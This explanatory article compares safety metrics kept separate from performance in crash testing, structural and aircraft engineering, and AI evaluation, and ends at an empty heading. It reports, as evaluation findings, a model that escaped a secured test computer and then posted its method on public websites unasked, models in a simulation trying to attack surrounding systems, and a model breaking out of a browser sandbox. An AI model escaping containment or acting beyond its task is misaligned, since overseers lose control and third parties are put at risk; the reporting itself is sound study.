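# Safety metrics in engineering that are measured independently of performance

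## What it means to measure safety apart from performance

A car's top speed and its crash rating come from different tests, run by different people. A driver finds the top speed by holding the accelerator down on a track until the car stops gaining speed, while engineers determine the crash rating by crashing the car. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund, runs several crash tests. In its moderate overlap front test, according to IIHS's *About our tests*, every vehicle travels at 40 miles per hour into a deformable aluminium barrier, which 40 percent of the vehicle's width strikes. Engineers then measure how far the structure has pushed into the cabin, what the sensors in the dummy recorded and how the dummy moved, and IIHS grades the car good, acceptable, marginal or poor. The test need not use the car's own engine. In the related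 small overlap test, according to AD&P's *How IIHS Crashes Vehicles*, a propulsion system brings the car up to speed and releases it about 25 centimetres before the barrier. A sports car and a family car of the same weight therefore hit the barrier with the same energy, even if their top speeds differ.

Engineers, drug regulators and security evaluators all measure safety separately from performance. A performance metric describes how well a product does its task, while a safety metric describes how likely the product is to do harm, or how well it protects people once something has gone wrong. People who buy or license a product have reason to want both, since a fast car may have a weak cabin. Artificial intelligence (AI) has added another reason. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) warns that a developer can present a gain in general ability as a gain in safety if the two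 scores rise together.

### Hazard, risk and exposure

A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm, such as ice on a road or a corroded valve in a chemical plant. Risk is the likelihood of harm combined with its severity. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines risk for AI in almost the same words. The same hazard can carry very different risks. For example, ice that threatens nobody on a closed road may kill several people on a motorway bend.

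Exposure is the amount of use over which one counts the harm: vehicle years, flight hours, hours worked or, for a chatbot, the number of requests. For a product in use, the quantities fit together roughly as follows:

expected harm = exposure × harmful events per unit of use × average severity

Most safety metrics capture only one of these factors. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 AI safety benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) and found that only 36 distinguished between levels of severity. It also shows why exposure matters. On one benchmark, Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused 97.8 percent of requests about self-harm and 95.1 percent of requests for hateful or toxic text. In a collection of real chatbot conversations, requests for hateful or toxic text were nearly three times as common as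 those about self-harm. Multiplying the share of requests that the model does not refuse by how often such requests occur gives about 1 unrefused self-harm request in 90,000 queries and about 1 in 15,000 for hateful text, a sixfold difference. These estimates still leave out how harmful each answer would be.

### Performance and propensity

What a bridge or a valve can do is nearly the same as what it does, but for people and AI systems the two differ. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) informally defines a capability as what a subject can do and a propensity as what it tends to do. For example, a model may be able to write a convincing lie but seldom write one.

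Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, turn this into mathematics. They start from a standard model in educational testing, in which the chance of success on a task depends on the gap between the subject's ability θ and the task's difficulty b:

P(success) = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

The number a sets how steeply the chance rises. At θ = b it is one half, and more ability never lowers it. A propensity needs a different curve, because a subject can have too much of it as well as too little. Each task therefore gets a lower limit L and an upper limit U:

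P(success) = A · σ(a(θ − L)) · σ(a(U − θ))

The factor A scales the curve so that it peaks at 1 midway between the limits. If U goes to infinity, so that no amount is too much, the formula reduces to the one for ability.

In one example, a subject chooses between $10 for certain, a 50 percent chance of $30 and a 1 percent chance of $500. The average winnings are $10, $15 and $5, so a reckless subject who takes the long shot and an over-cautious one who takes the $10 both win less on average than one who picks the middle option. It also matters that safety tests penalize both too little caution and too much. A score that counts refusals of dangerous requests but ignores refusals of harmless ones penalizes only too little caution, so a model that refuses everything gets full marks.

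Separating safety from performance takes care, because a wrong answer may come from a lack of ability or from a tendency, or propensity, to answer that way. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues therefore wrote questions so easy that ability should not decide the outcome. They found that propensities and capabilities together predicted behaviour better than either alone. These measurements are still coarse. Romero and colleagues had one language model write questions for 28 propensities, each aimed at a known range on a seven-level scale, and had a second model estimate that range without being shown it. The second model matched both ends of the range exactly for 30.5 percent of the questions and came within one level at both ends for 83.2 percent. A harder limit is that easy questions cannot elicit a harmful act that only a very capable system could carry out.

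### Three meanings of "independent"

People who call a safety metric independent of performance may mean any of three things. The metric may measure a different quantity, as cabin intrusion differs from speed. It may come from a separate test, or from assessors outside the company that made the product. Or it may be statistically independent, meaning that across many products, knowing how well one performs doesn't help predict its safety score. A metric can have any one of these properties without the others. The IIHS rating has the first two by design, but data are needed to determine whether it has the third.

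The MACHIAVELLI benchmark measures different quantities in a single test. As Ren and colleagues describe it, AI agents play text-based adventure games, and the benchmark scores their competence, power-seeking and harmfulness. Competence and harmfulness are different things, but nothing in the set-up prevents their scores from being correlated, since an agent that gets further in a game may also have more chances to do harm.

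Separate assessors can also measure plain performance. Before Anthropic released its 2026 model Claude Mythos Preview, it gave outside partners an early version to test for skill at cyberattacks. The model completed a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take an expert an estimated ten hours or more, but failed in a simulated industrial control environment. These results are more credible than the company's own would be, but they still measure only what the model can do, not what it tends to do.

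A test can be statistically independent of a performance measure without being separate from it in any other sense. Suppose a carmaker tests whether each of its models can reach 60 miles per hour, on its own track and on the same day that it tests their top speed. Both are performance tests, but if every model passes the first, its results never vary, which makes them statistically independent of top speed but also useless. IIHS reports that every vehicle now earns a good rating in the original version of the moderate overlap test, so that test no longer distinguishes between new cars, even on safety. Ren and colleagues make a similar point about AI benchmarks, that a high correlation with general ability is a warning, but a low one does not show that a benchmark is any good.

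The kind of independence that matters depends on the concern. Outside assessors help when a company rates its own product too favorably, but not when a safety test turns out to measure general ability, because they would run the same test and get the same answer.

### Why reliability is not safety

Reliability is the quantity people most often mistake for safety. Bengio and colleagues define a reliable AI system as one that consistently performs its intended function under the conditions it was designed for, and a safe system as one that is unlikely to cause harm. The definitions differ because an intended function can be harmful, or become harmful when conditions change.

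A system can be reliable without being safe, as MIT engineer Nancy Leveson explains in a column in Communications of the ACM. A gun is both reliable and safe when someone fires it in an empty desert, pointing it away from themselves. It is just as reliable in a crowded shopping mall, but firing it there may kill somebody. A chemical plant can turn out its product without interruption while it pollutes the land around it. Leveson also cites the guidance software of the Ariane 4 rocket, which caused no trouble until engineers reused it in the Ariane 5, where it led to an explosion and the loss of a satellite.

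Safety and reliability can conflict. A plant that shuts down at the first odd sensor reading produces less reliably, but it is quite possibly safer for the people who live nearby.

Reliability was once a reasonable stand-in for safety. In MIT News' *Q&A with Nancy Leveson*, she explains that engineers could test the simpler electromechanical systems of the past exhaustively and remove design errors before anyone used them. The remaining accidents were caused by component failures, among which she counts operator mistakes, so a low failure rate meant fewer accidents. That link no longer holds for systems that use software, because they can have too many possible states to test. The aircraft collision-avoidance system TCAS has about 10^40, according to an estimate she cites in Communications of the ACM. Accidents now increasingly happen when components that all work as specified interact in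 a way nobody foresaw.

Leveson writes that flawed requirements were at fault in all of the hundreds of software-related accidents she has examined, and that none came from a faulty implementation of correct, complete and safe requirements. Accidents are a skewed sample because they leave out the cases in which testing caught a coding error in time, and investigators may disagree about whether a fault is a flawed requirement or a bug. Neither problem undermines her main point that a test against the specification cannot reveal that the specification is dangerous.

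### When one ability serves both usefulness and safety

The parts that make a car fast are largely different from those that protect its driver. But in an AI system, abilities such as reasoning or knowledge of chemistry affect both how useful and how safe it is.

A pupil might ask a chatbot that teaches chemistry which cleaning products should never be mixed. To give a proper warning, the model must know which ones react to form a poisonous gas, but someone who wants to make the gas could use the same knowledge. A model without it would be less helpful to the poisoner, but it would also be a worse tutor and fail to warn the pupil. So whether the knowledge makes the product safer depends on who is asking and how the model responds. Yu and colleagues give a more extreme example. OpenAI's GPT-5 is better than the earlier GPT-2 by any ordinary measure of performance, yet one may judge it less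 safe because it can produce harmful outputs, such as weapon designs, that GPT-2 cannot.

Ren and colleagues argue that more capable systems are less likely to cause random accidents but could do more harm if used maliciously. They add that speed and security are easier to tell apart in ordinary computer systems.

Recognising a hazard also takes ability. *LabSafety Bench* (2024) tested 19 models on laboratory safety, and none scored above 70 percent in identifying hazards. Those models are old now and the figure is probably out of date, but an assistant that misses a hazard will not warn anyone about it, however cautious its training has made it. *LABSHIELD* (2026), a benchmark for laboratory robots, gives transparent glassware as an example of a hazard that is hard to see, and a robot that fails to see it may knock it over.

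Greater ability can also change how much a system is used, as in Anthropic's account of Claude Mythos Preview. The company called it the best-aligned model it had released, meaning roughly that its behaviour conformed most closely to what the company intended. It also thought the model probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any it had released. It compared the model to a seasoned mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but is hired for harder climbs, where the added danger can outweigh the added care. Anthropic's staff had similarly come to use the model more widely, often giving it more access and less supervision.

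One incident involved both ability and propensity. In a test, a simulated user told an earlier version of the model to try to escape from a secured computer and get a message to the researcher. The model reached the open internet and sent the message, as the user had asked. It then posted details of its method on several obscure public websites, which nobody had asked for. A weaker model with the same tendency could not have posted these details because it would not have found a way out.

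Suppose that harmful acts become half as frequent per session, that each does twice the damage, and that people run three times as many sessions. Expected harm triples, but a test of propensity alone shows an improvement. These numbers are invented, and Anthropic's judgement about its own model rests on reasoning and a few dozen significant incidents inside the company, which is thin evidence for any rate. Still, the assessments did err in this direction. Every one that isolated propensities rated the model as lower in risk than its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6. The automated audits also failed to show how severe the incidents could be, because they were poor imitations of the long sessions on networked computers in which the incidents occurred.

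Greater ability can therefore make a product safer or less safe, and a method that separates safety from performance in one product may fail in another. A safety metric works only if certain things are true of the product. For the front crash test, engineers must be able to load and measure the structure that protects the driver, without using the engine. Reliability can stand in for safety only if the designers removed the dangerous design errors before anyone used the product. An evaluator of an AI system cannot assume that such conditions hold and has to demonstrate them.

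## Safety factors calculated for structures

Structural engineers calculate most of their safety figures because they rarely build a second bridge to test it to failure, whereas carmakers can crash a few cars to learn how well the rest will protect people. The oldest of these figures is the safety factor, the strength of a structure divided by the load it has to carry. A beam that breaks at 150 kilonewtons and has to carry 100 has a safety factor of 1.5 and a safety margin of 50 kilonewtons. Engineers also use "safety factor" for the minimum that a law, code or contract imposes, so a beam may have a factor of 1.8 where the code requires 1.5.

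A structure's safety factor is not independent of its performance, although it is a different number from the load. A beam's job is to bear weight, and its safety factor measures how much more weight it could bear than it has to. Thicker steel therefore makes a beam both more capable and safer, whereas a bigger engine makes a car more capable without making its cabin safer.

### Why engineers build in a surplus

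The term "factor of safety" dates from the early nineteenth century, when iron structures were new. Stromeyer (1914), in *Factor of Safety*, wrote that engineers adopted it to reassure the people who would use these structures. They may also have hoped that competing for high factors would make structures safer, and the engineer William Fairbairn seems at one time to have advocated a factor of seven. The public preferred to leave technical matters to the experts, who among themselves took the term to mean a "measure of our ignorance".

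Engineers disagreed about how large the factor should be. According to an informal retelling, *1849-1850 Royal Commission bridge safety factor study*, a British commission asked bridge designers in 1849. One answered three and another seven, and the commission settled on six. *Modern Steam Practice*, a handbook of the period, reports that the engineer Rankine and others wanted a factor of eight for boilers, because steam is a live load (one that varies in use). The handbook's author saw no reason for so large a factor, because wrought iron keeps its strength well above the temperature of steam, and a lighter boiler would also have been worth money.

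Safety factors allow for several kinds of uncertainty. Engineers don't know exactly how much snow will fall on a roof or how many people will crowd onto a balcony. Two steel bars from the same mill differ in strength, and a welder may do a poor job. Formulas may also simplify how a structure behaves, for example by treating a joint as perfectly rigid when the real one flexes slightly.

*Factors of safety* (2025), an engineer's explanation for general readers, shows load and strength as two bell-shaped curves. A structure can fail where the curves overlap, because an unusually high load may meet an unusually low strength. A larger safety factor moves the curves apart. The load curve is typically wider, but a water tank is an exception because it can never be more than full. Its designer can therefore use a smaller factor for the same safety. For most of history, according to the same explanation,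 engineers chose their factors from experience.

Engineers still needed a safety margin after their calculations improved. *A history of the safety factors* (2011) calls it strange that engineers calculate loads and stresses to a precision of 0.01 percent and then add a margin of 50 to 100 percent.

### The reliability index

A safety factor based on averages leaves out how widely the real values scatter around them. The reliability index, β, includes the scatter. Call the strength R and the load S, and suppose that both follow normal distributions and are independent of each other. The margin is then M = R − S, and the structure fails if M is below zero. The mean of M is the mean strength minus the mean load. Its variance is the sum of the two variances, because scatter in either quantity adds to the scatter of the difference. The index is the mean of M divided by its standard deviation:

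β = (mean strength − mean load) / √(variance of strength + variance of load)

The reliability index, β, is the number of standard deviations between the average margin and failure. The probability of failure is Φ(−β), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x.

Two structures can have the same mean strength of 150 and the same mean load of 100 but differ in how much their strength and load vary. One might be built from uneven materials and bear unpredictable loads, while the other is built from consistent materials and bears steady loads.

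| | Uneven structure | Consistent structure |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of strength | 15 | 6 |
| Standard deviation of load | 20 | 8 |
| Standard deviation of margin | √(225 + 400) = 25 | √(36 + 64) = 10 |
| Safety factor | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Reliability index β | 50 / 25 = 2 | 50 / 10 = 5 |
| Probability of failure | about 2.3 percent | about 3 in 10 million |

The safety factors are equal, but the uneven structure is almost 80,000 times as likely to fail. To reach β = 5 without reducing the scatter, an engineer would have to raise its mean strength to 225, a safety factor of 2.25. The consistent structure would reach β = 2 with a factor of only 1.2. Quality control that reduces scatter can therefore replace some of the extra steel a structure would otherwise need.

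The result depends on the assumption that strength and load are independent. Cold weather can bring heavy snow and also make some steels brittle, so the load can be high when the strength is low. If the correlation between strength and load in the uneven structure were −0.5, the standard deviation of the margin would rise from 25 to about 30, β would fall to 1.6, and the probability of failure would more than double, to 5 percent.

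A failure probability like 3 in 10 million is too small to check by observing a few bridges. *Risk Analysis in Civil Engineering* points out that engineers rarely know the actual stresses in a structure and that, since most structures don't collapse, their real reserves of strength generally remain unknown. The calculated probability depends on the far ends of the curves, which are mostly extrapolated from the middle. β is therefore more trustworthy for comparing two designs than for predicting how many structures will collapse.

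### Partial factors and target reliabilities

Design offices seldom calculate β for every beam. Most modern codes use partial factors instead, which make a separate allowance for each source of uncertainty. The engineer starts from cautious values, typically a strength Rk that about 95 percent of samples exceed and a load Ek that is seldom exceeded. The engineer then divides the strength by one factor, multiplies the load by another and checks that

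γE × Ek ≤ Rk / γM

The Eurocodes, the European structural codes, usually recommend multiplying permanent loads, such as the structure's own weight, by 1.35 and variable loads, such as people and furniture, by 1.5. If the permanent load is 60 and the variable load is 40, the design load is 60 × 1.35 + 40 × 1.5 = 141. Steel has a factor of about 1.0 against yielding, so a steel member needs a strength of 141. Concrete, which varies more, has a factor of 1.5, so a concrete member needs about 212.

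Code writers choose the partial factors to reach a target reliability. For ordinary buildings the usual Eurocode target is β = 3.8 over fifty years, or a failure probability of about 7 in 100,000. One set of factors has to serve many kinds of structure, so some designs come out above the target and others below. Code formulas also tend to be simple and conservative, which creates what *Structural design code of the 21th century*, a research project at the Technical University of Munich, calls hidden safety. Its researchers want to find it because it uses extra material.

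In *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, Doorn and Hansson (2011) argue that engineers need both probabilistic assessment and safety factors. Probabilistic assessment helps engineers set priorities and compare safety measures, but in most applications too much is uncertain for it to give an objective probability of failure. They consider safety factors indispensable for protecting against dangers to which nobody can assign a meaningful probability.

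### What the calculation leaves out

Thorburn and MacArthur, writing in the journal of Britain's Institution of Structural Engineers, argue that too much emphasis on partial factors hides the real risk of failure. They say that adjusting the factors affects cost and serviceability, but that the greatest danger to the public is gross error in design or construction.

Simple arithmetic supports them. If one structure in 10,000 contained a gross error and half of those structures collapsed, errors alone would give a failure probability of 5 in 100,000, about 170 times the 3 in 10 million calculated for the consistent structure. Raising its β from 5 to 6 would make almost no difference to the total. The error rate is invented, but at any realistic rate, errors would probably still add far more to the total than the calculated probability does.

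Such an error caused the collapse of two walkways in the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City in July 1981, which killed 114 people. The walkways hung one above the other over the lobby. In the original design, long steel rods ran from the ceiling through the upper walkway to the lower one, and each rod had a separate nut under each walkway to hold it up. The nuts under the upper walkway therefore carried only that walkway. During construction, the steel fabricator proposed replacing each long rod with two shorter ones, one from the ceiling to the upper walkway and another from the upper walkway to the lower. With this change, the lower walkway hung from the beams of the upper one, and the nuts under those beams had to carry both walkways.

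The change doubled the load on the connection. This would have reduced a safety factor of 1.5 to 0.75, below the failure threshold of 1. Federal investigators found that even the original design fell short of the city's building code, so the actual connection had no such surplus to begin with. The engineers approved the change without recalculating the connection. A slightly larger partial factor in the code would not have helped, because nobody applied the code to the connection as built.

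A correct calculation can also miss the way a structure will fail. The designers of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State allowed for a steady wind pressure far greater than that of the wind that destroyed it in 1940, but they did not foresee that a moderate wind could set the deck twisting until it broke apart. A β calculated for steady pressure would have been accurate but irrelevant to this failure. Engineers therefore also design for robustness, so that the loss of one part does not bring down the rest. Vrouwenvelder, in *Reliability based structural design*, notes that reliability theory should in principle be able to handle all the uncertainties, but present practice still uses robustness design as well.

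Owners can also reduce a structure's safety margin after it is built, without altering the structure, by letting it carry heavier loads. If heavier lorries raise the mean load on the consistent structure from 100 to 125, its safety factor falls from 1.5 to 1.2 and its β from 5 to 2.5. The probability of failure rises from about 3 in 10 million to about 6 in 1,000.

### Margins in AI safety frameworks

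AI developers use the same vocabulary for a margin that runs the other way. A bridge becomes dangerous when it is too weak, while an AI model may become dangerous when it is able enough to, say, break into well-protected computers. The margin is usually the gap between the model's measured capability and a threshold at which the developer expects severe harm to become possible. In the formula for β, the threshold takes the place of strength and the model's capability takes the place of load:

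β = (threshold − measured capability) / √(variance of threshold + variance of measurement)

Progress in AI lowers β, as heavier lorries do. In an invented example, the threshold is 150, the measured capability is 100 and the standard deviations are 15 and 20, so β is 2. If capability rises by 5 points a month, β falls to 1 after five months, which means a 16 percent chance that the model has already crossed the threshold. After ten months β is zero and the chance is 50 percent. A developer who needs six months to build safeguards, and wants β to be at least 2 when they are ready, has to start when measured capability is 70, which leaves 50 points for uncertainty and 30 for progress. No AI test yet has a scale that would allow this calculation to be done with confidence.

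The European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, contains no such sum either. It gives developers a way to comply with the EU's AI Act. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, considers its safety chapter the clearest statement to date of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their most advanced models. The chapter, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires developers to set measurable tiers for each major risk. They must define the tiers by capability and may add propensities or risk estimates. They must also include at least one tier that the model has not reached.

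Developers then decide whether the risk is acceptable, "incorporating a safety margin". The margin must be appropriate to the risk and allow for three things that may go wrong:

- the model may become more capable after the assessment
- testers may fail to bring out everything it can do
- people may get around the safeguards

These resemble structural engineers' worries about heavier use, underestimated loads and poor workmanship. But the Code doesn't specify a number for the margin or a method for calculating it. Developers have to explain their margins to the AI Office, the EU body that oversees the rules, and describe the foreseeable conditions that would invalidate their reasoning. They also have to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached, which is sensible because the margin shrinks.

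Anthropic's wording was no more exact. An earlier version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to keep its existing protections if a model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. The early versions also committed it to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026. Version 3.1 of the policy (2026) has sections on a safety roadmap, risk reports and external review.

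OpenAI has a more definite rule in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026. The company promises "appropriate safety margins" and gives the example of having treated models as past a threshold when it could not rule out that they had crossed it. It also regards a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. Structural engineers similarly design a beam for the weakest steel they are likely to get, but they can say that about 95 percent of samples are stronger than the design value. OpenAI's "cannot rule out" standard has no such percentage.

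### How Astra used up its margin

OpenAI sets out its main thresholds in its Preparedness Framework, which it revised in 2025. It defines a model of High capability as one that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a model of Critical capability as one that could open unprecedented routes. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal.

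In February 2026, OpenAI released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. On 7 August, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that OpenAI could not rule out Critical capability in its next model, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra met the threshold, about seven months after the first High model's release. By applying a cautious rule, OpenAI had given 25 days' notice of the final designation.

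The evidence also shows that such a gap is hard to measure. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, but a perfect score does not measure how far a model's ability exceeds the test. OpenAI also worried that Astra might have seen the answers in training, so it built another test from 20 more recent flaws. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unreported flaws. In expert-led assessments, it broke out of a protected browser and gained full control of a well-protected operating system from an ordinary user's account. These results fit the description of Critical capability well, but that description is not numerical, so the gap between it and a test score cannot be calculated.

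OpenAI still planned to release Astra, with restricted access to its most advanced cyber abilities. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows the release of a model that crosses a threshold if safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk, and it requires a Critical model to have those safeguards during development too. Once Astra had no margin left, its safety depended on these safeguards and on how it tended to behave. OpenAI reported that in its own tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests designed to trick it into forbidden cyber work, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In another of the company's tests, a simulation that tempted models to attack the surrounding systems instead of doing their task, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56 percent of runs and Astra in none. Like surplus steel, the safeguards have a drawback. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most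 powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that they may slow or stop legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

Developers can also move the limit. OpenAI once said that it would not release any model above "medium" risk. In April 2025, it said that it would consider releasing high-risk models with suitable precautions, and even critical-risk ones if a rival had already released something similar (Fortune, 2025). A critic wrote at the time, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, that the company had not yet worked out how to respond to Critical capabilities. OpenAI did much of that work in the summer of 2026, when it already had the model, and delayed parts of Astra's development and release to do it. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that OpenAI would revise the framework again. OpenAI has since held back a later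 model, GPT-6.1 Astra, and introduced safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough), according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

A capability threshold can therefore work as an alarm, but it isn't yet a safety factor, because neither the threshold nor the distance to it has a unit. The structural method may suit the safeguards better, with the safeguards as the structure and attacks as the load, because more strength then means more safety, as it does in a bridge. If skilled testers needed 200 hours to get past the safeguards and a likely attacker could spend 50, the factor would be 4. Unlike wind, however, attackers look for the weakest joint, and once one of them publishes a working method, the next may need only a few minutes.

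## Load margins and failure probabilities in aircraft certification

An aircraft designer cannot add strength as freely as a bridge designer, because the aircraft has to lift every extra kilogram on every flight. Before a new type of airliner may carry passengers, its maker must show a regulator that the design meets a long list of requirements, in a process called certification. The main regulators are the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). Their requirements include load margins for the structure, reserves of speed and climb, and limits on how often the aircraft's systems may fail.

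### Limit load and ultimate load

The limit load is the largest load that engineers expect an aircraft to meet in service. Sieker (2012) writes in *QF 32 and the Airbus A380* that designers of every airliner must allow for loads from +2.5 g to −1 g in manoeuvres with the flaps retracted. At +2.5 g the wings carry two and a half times the aircraft's weight. The ultimate load is 1.5 times the limit load, so the wings must be able to carry 3.75 times the aircraft's weight.

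Each load has its own definition of failure. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Strength and deformation* (2010), the structure must support the limit load without harmful permanent deformation and the ultimate load for at least three seconds without breaking. At loads between the two, a wing may bend permanently. A safety factor of 1.5 is much smaller than the six that the British commission chose for iron bridges, but aircraft engineers know their materials well, inspect every aircraft regularly and can break a full-size wing to check their calculations.

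Airbus ran a static test on the A380 in February 2006. Engineers held the airframe in a rig and bent the wings slowly upwards. The wing had already passed the limit load, according to AIN's *Airbus thinks it has overcome A380 structural test failure* (2006). It fractured at 145 percent of that load, 3.3 percent short of the target, with its tip more than 24 feet out of position, according to AVweb's *Is The A380 Ready For Prime Time?*. HeraldNet's *A380 wing tests* reports that Airbus's head of engineering put the break between 1.45 and 1.5 times the limit load.

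Airbus did not repeat the test. According to Flight International, the co-chief executive of its majority shareholder told reporters a month later that the company had enough evidence that the wing was good and might reinforce it locally. Certification rules accept calculation in place of a test if earlier tests have shown the method to be reliable. Airbus added about 30 kilograms of reinforcement and used calculations, checked against the test, to show that the strengthened wing would reach the ultimate load. The European and American regulators certified the aircraft that December. Their evidence was weaker than a passed test but much better than bridge engineers usually have, because the calculation had to reach only 3 percent beyond a load at which a real wing had broken.

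### Reserves of speed and climb

Other safety requirements are stated in units of performance. A wing that flies too slowly stalls, meaning the air no longer flows smoothly over it and it loses much of its lift. American and European rules require an airliner to approach the runway at no less than 1.23 times its stall speed. Since the available lift grows with the square of speed, the wing can produce 1.23² ≈ 1.5 times the aircraft's weight before it stalls, which leaves enough for a gust or a steep turn. But the brakes must absorb about 50 percent more energy than they would at the stall speed, and a pilot who adds still more speed for safety may run off the end of the runway.

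The rules also require a twin-engined airliner to be able to keep climbing after take-off if one engine fails. Once the wheels are up, it must climb at least 24 metres for every 1,000 metres it travels forward. A four-engined aircraft, which loses only a quarter of its thrust, must climb at least 30 metres. On a hot day, when engines produce less thrust, an airline may have to leave passengers or cargo behind to meet the requirement.

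An aircraft's climb after an engine failure is assessed separately from its ordinary performance. The regulator specifies the emergency in which engineers measure the climb, and a maker cannot offset a poor result with a fast cruise. The metric is not statistically independent of performance, however, because more powerful engines improve both this climb and the ordinary one.

### Severity and allowed probability

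An airliner also depends on hydraulics, electronics and software, which can fail even if the wings are strong and the engines powerful. For these systems, regulators use an inverse rule: the worse the effect of a failure, the rarer it has to be. The guidance in the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) gives these limits:

| Severity | Typical effect | Allowed probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
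| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | about 10⁻³ |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | about 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous | Crew too overloaded to be relied on, or a few serious or fatal injuries | about 10⁻⁷ |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | about 10⁻⁹ |

Engineers begin with what the aircraft has to do, such as steer or brake, and ask what would happen if each function failed or malfunctioned. They then trace each serious outcome back to the combinations of broken parts that could cause it. An additional rule is that no single failure, however unlikely, may cause a catastrophic outcome.

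Designers usually meet the catastrophic limit by duplicating parts. Suppose an aircraft has two control channels, each of which fails once in 100,000 flight hours. If the failures are independent, the chance that both occur in the same hour is 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰, a tenth of the limit. But if 1 percent of failures have a cause that disables both channels, such as a fire or the failure of a shared power supply, the aircraft loses both about once in 10 million hours, which is a hundred times the limit. The FAA therefore counts any set of failures as a single failure unless the maker can show that they are independent.

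### Where one in a billion came from

British regulators worked out the 10⁻⁹ figure from their rules for Concorde, the supersonic airliner, which they drew up in the 1960s. As the FAA tells it, they put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that a tenth of these were due to the design of aircraft systems. They then assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions and divided the allowance equally:

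10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

Vertical's *Understanding aircraft system safety assessments* starts from a different figure, about four accidents per million hours in the 1970s. A tenth of that, the share attributed to systems, is four per 10 million hours. On that basis, regulators were deliberately seeking a fourfold reduction when they set the target at one per 10 million, whereas by the FAA's account they were allowing systems roughly their existing share of accidents.

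The figure of 100 catastrophic failure conditions per aircraft was an assumption, which regulators adopted because adding up the probability of every hazard had proved impractical. An aircraft with 1,000 such conditions, each exactly at the limit, would average one severe accident from system failures every million flight hours. Even with 100 conditions, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years would average nine such accidents in total. Real designs do better, partly because most conditions are much rarer than the limit allows.

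The best argument for 10⁻⁹ is the safety record of the aircraft certified with it. The FAA has kept the number because experience in service has shown that the results are acceptable. It does not treat the number as a target for accident rates, and it does not accept meeting the number as sufficient proof of safety if experience shows that the failure can happen.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two 737 MAX airliners crashed, off Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. Both crashes involved a flight-control function called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System). Boeing had added MCAS because the larger engines changed how the aircraft handled with its nose high. If a sensor measured too steep an angle between the wing and the oncoming air, MCAS moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only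 one at a time.

Boeing's engineers classified unintended movement of the tail by MCAS as a major hazard in normal flight, because they assumed that pilots would recognise the movement and correct it within about four seconds. If necessary, the pilots could switch off the tail's electric motor, as they had learned to do for other faults. Certification rules allow a major failure about once in 100,000 flight hours, and the ban on single failures does not apply to it. Boeing could therefore let MCAS depend on one sensor.

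Several things undermined that assumption. During development, Boeing increased the distance that MCAS could move the tail at low speed from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees but kept the hazard in the same class. MCAS could also start again after each correction by the pilots. In both accidents, a false sensor reading repeatedly activated MCAS and triggered a stall warning and alerts about airspeed and altitude. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing's simulator tests left out these alerts because the testers moved the tail without simulating the failed sensor, so their pilots faced a much simpler problem. Congressional investigators later reported that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic.

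Meeting the limit for catastrophic failures depended heavily on the pilots. Suppose, for illustration, that a sensor gives a false reading once in 100,000 flight hours. If one crew in ten fails to recover, an aircraft is lost every million hours, which is a thousand times the limit. To stay within it, no more than one crew in 10,000 could fail. Two crashes in the fleet's first two years suggest an actual loss rate of around one per million hours.

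The multiplication was correct, but Boeing had in effect assumed that the pilots would recover 100 percent of the time, which put the hazard in a class that did not require the stricter analysis. In the redesigned aircraft, MCAS compares both angle-of-attack sensors, acts only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and cannot move the tail farther than pilots can counter with the control column.

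After the crashes, Congress passed a law in 2020 that led the FAA to ask makers to document pilot response times. FAA guidance also asks them to verify that crews will notice a failure and can reasonably be expected to deal with it in time, using simulator or flight tests in complex situations. These checks are an improvement, but the agency still considers it infeasible to put a probability on crew error. An analyst may still assume that the crew will succeed, with no allowance for error, if the signs of a failure are recognisable and the workload is not excessive.

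### The 2024 revision of the rule

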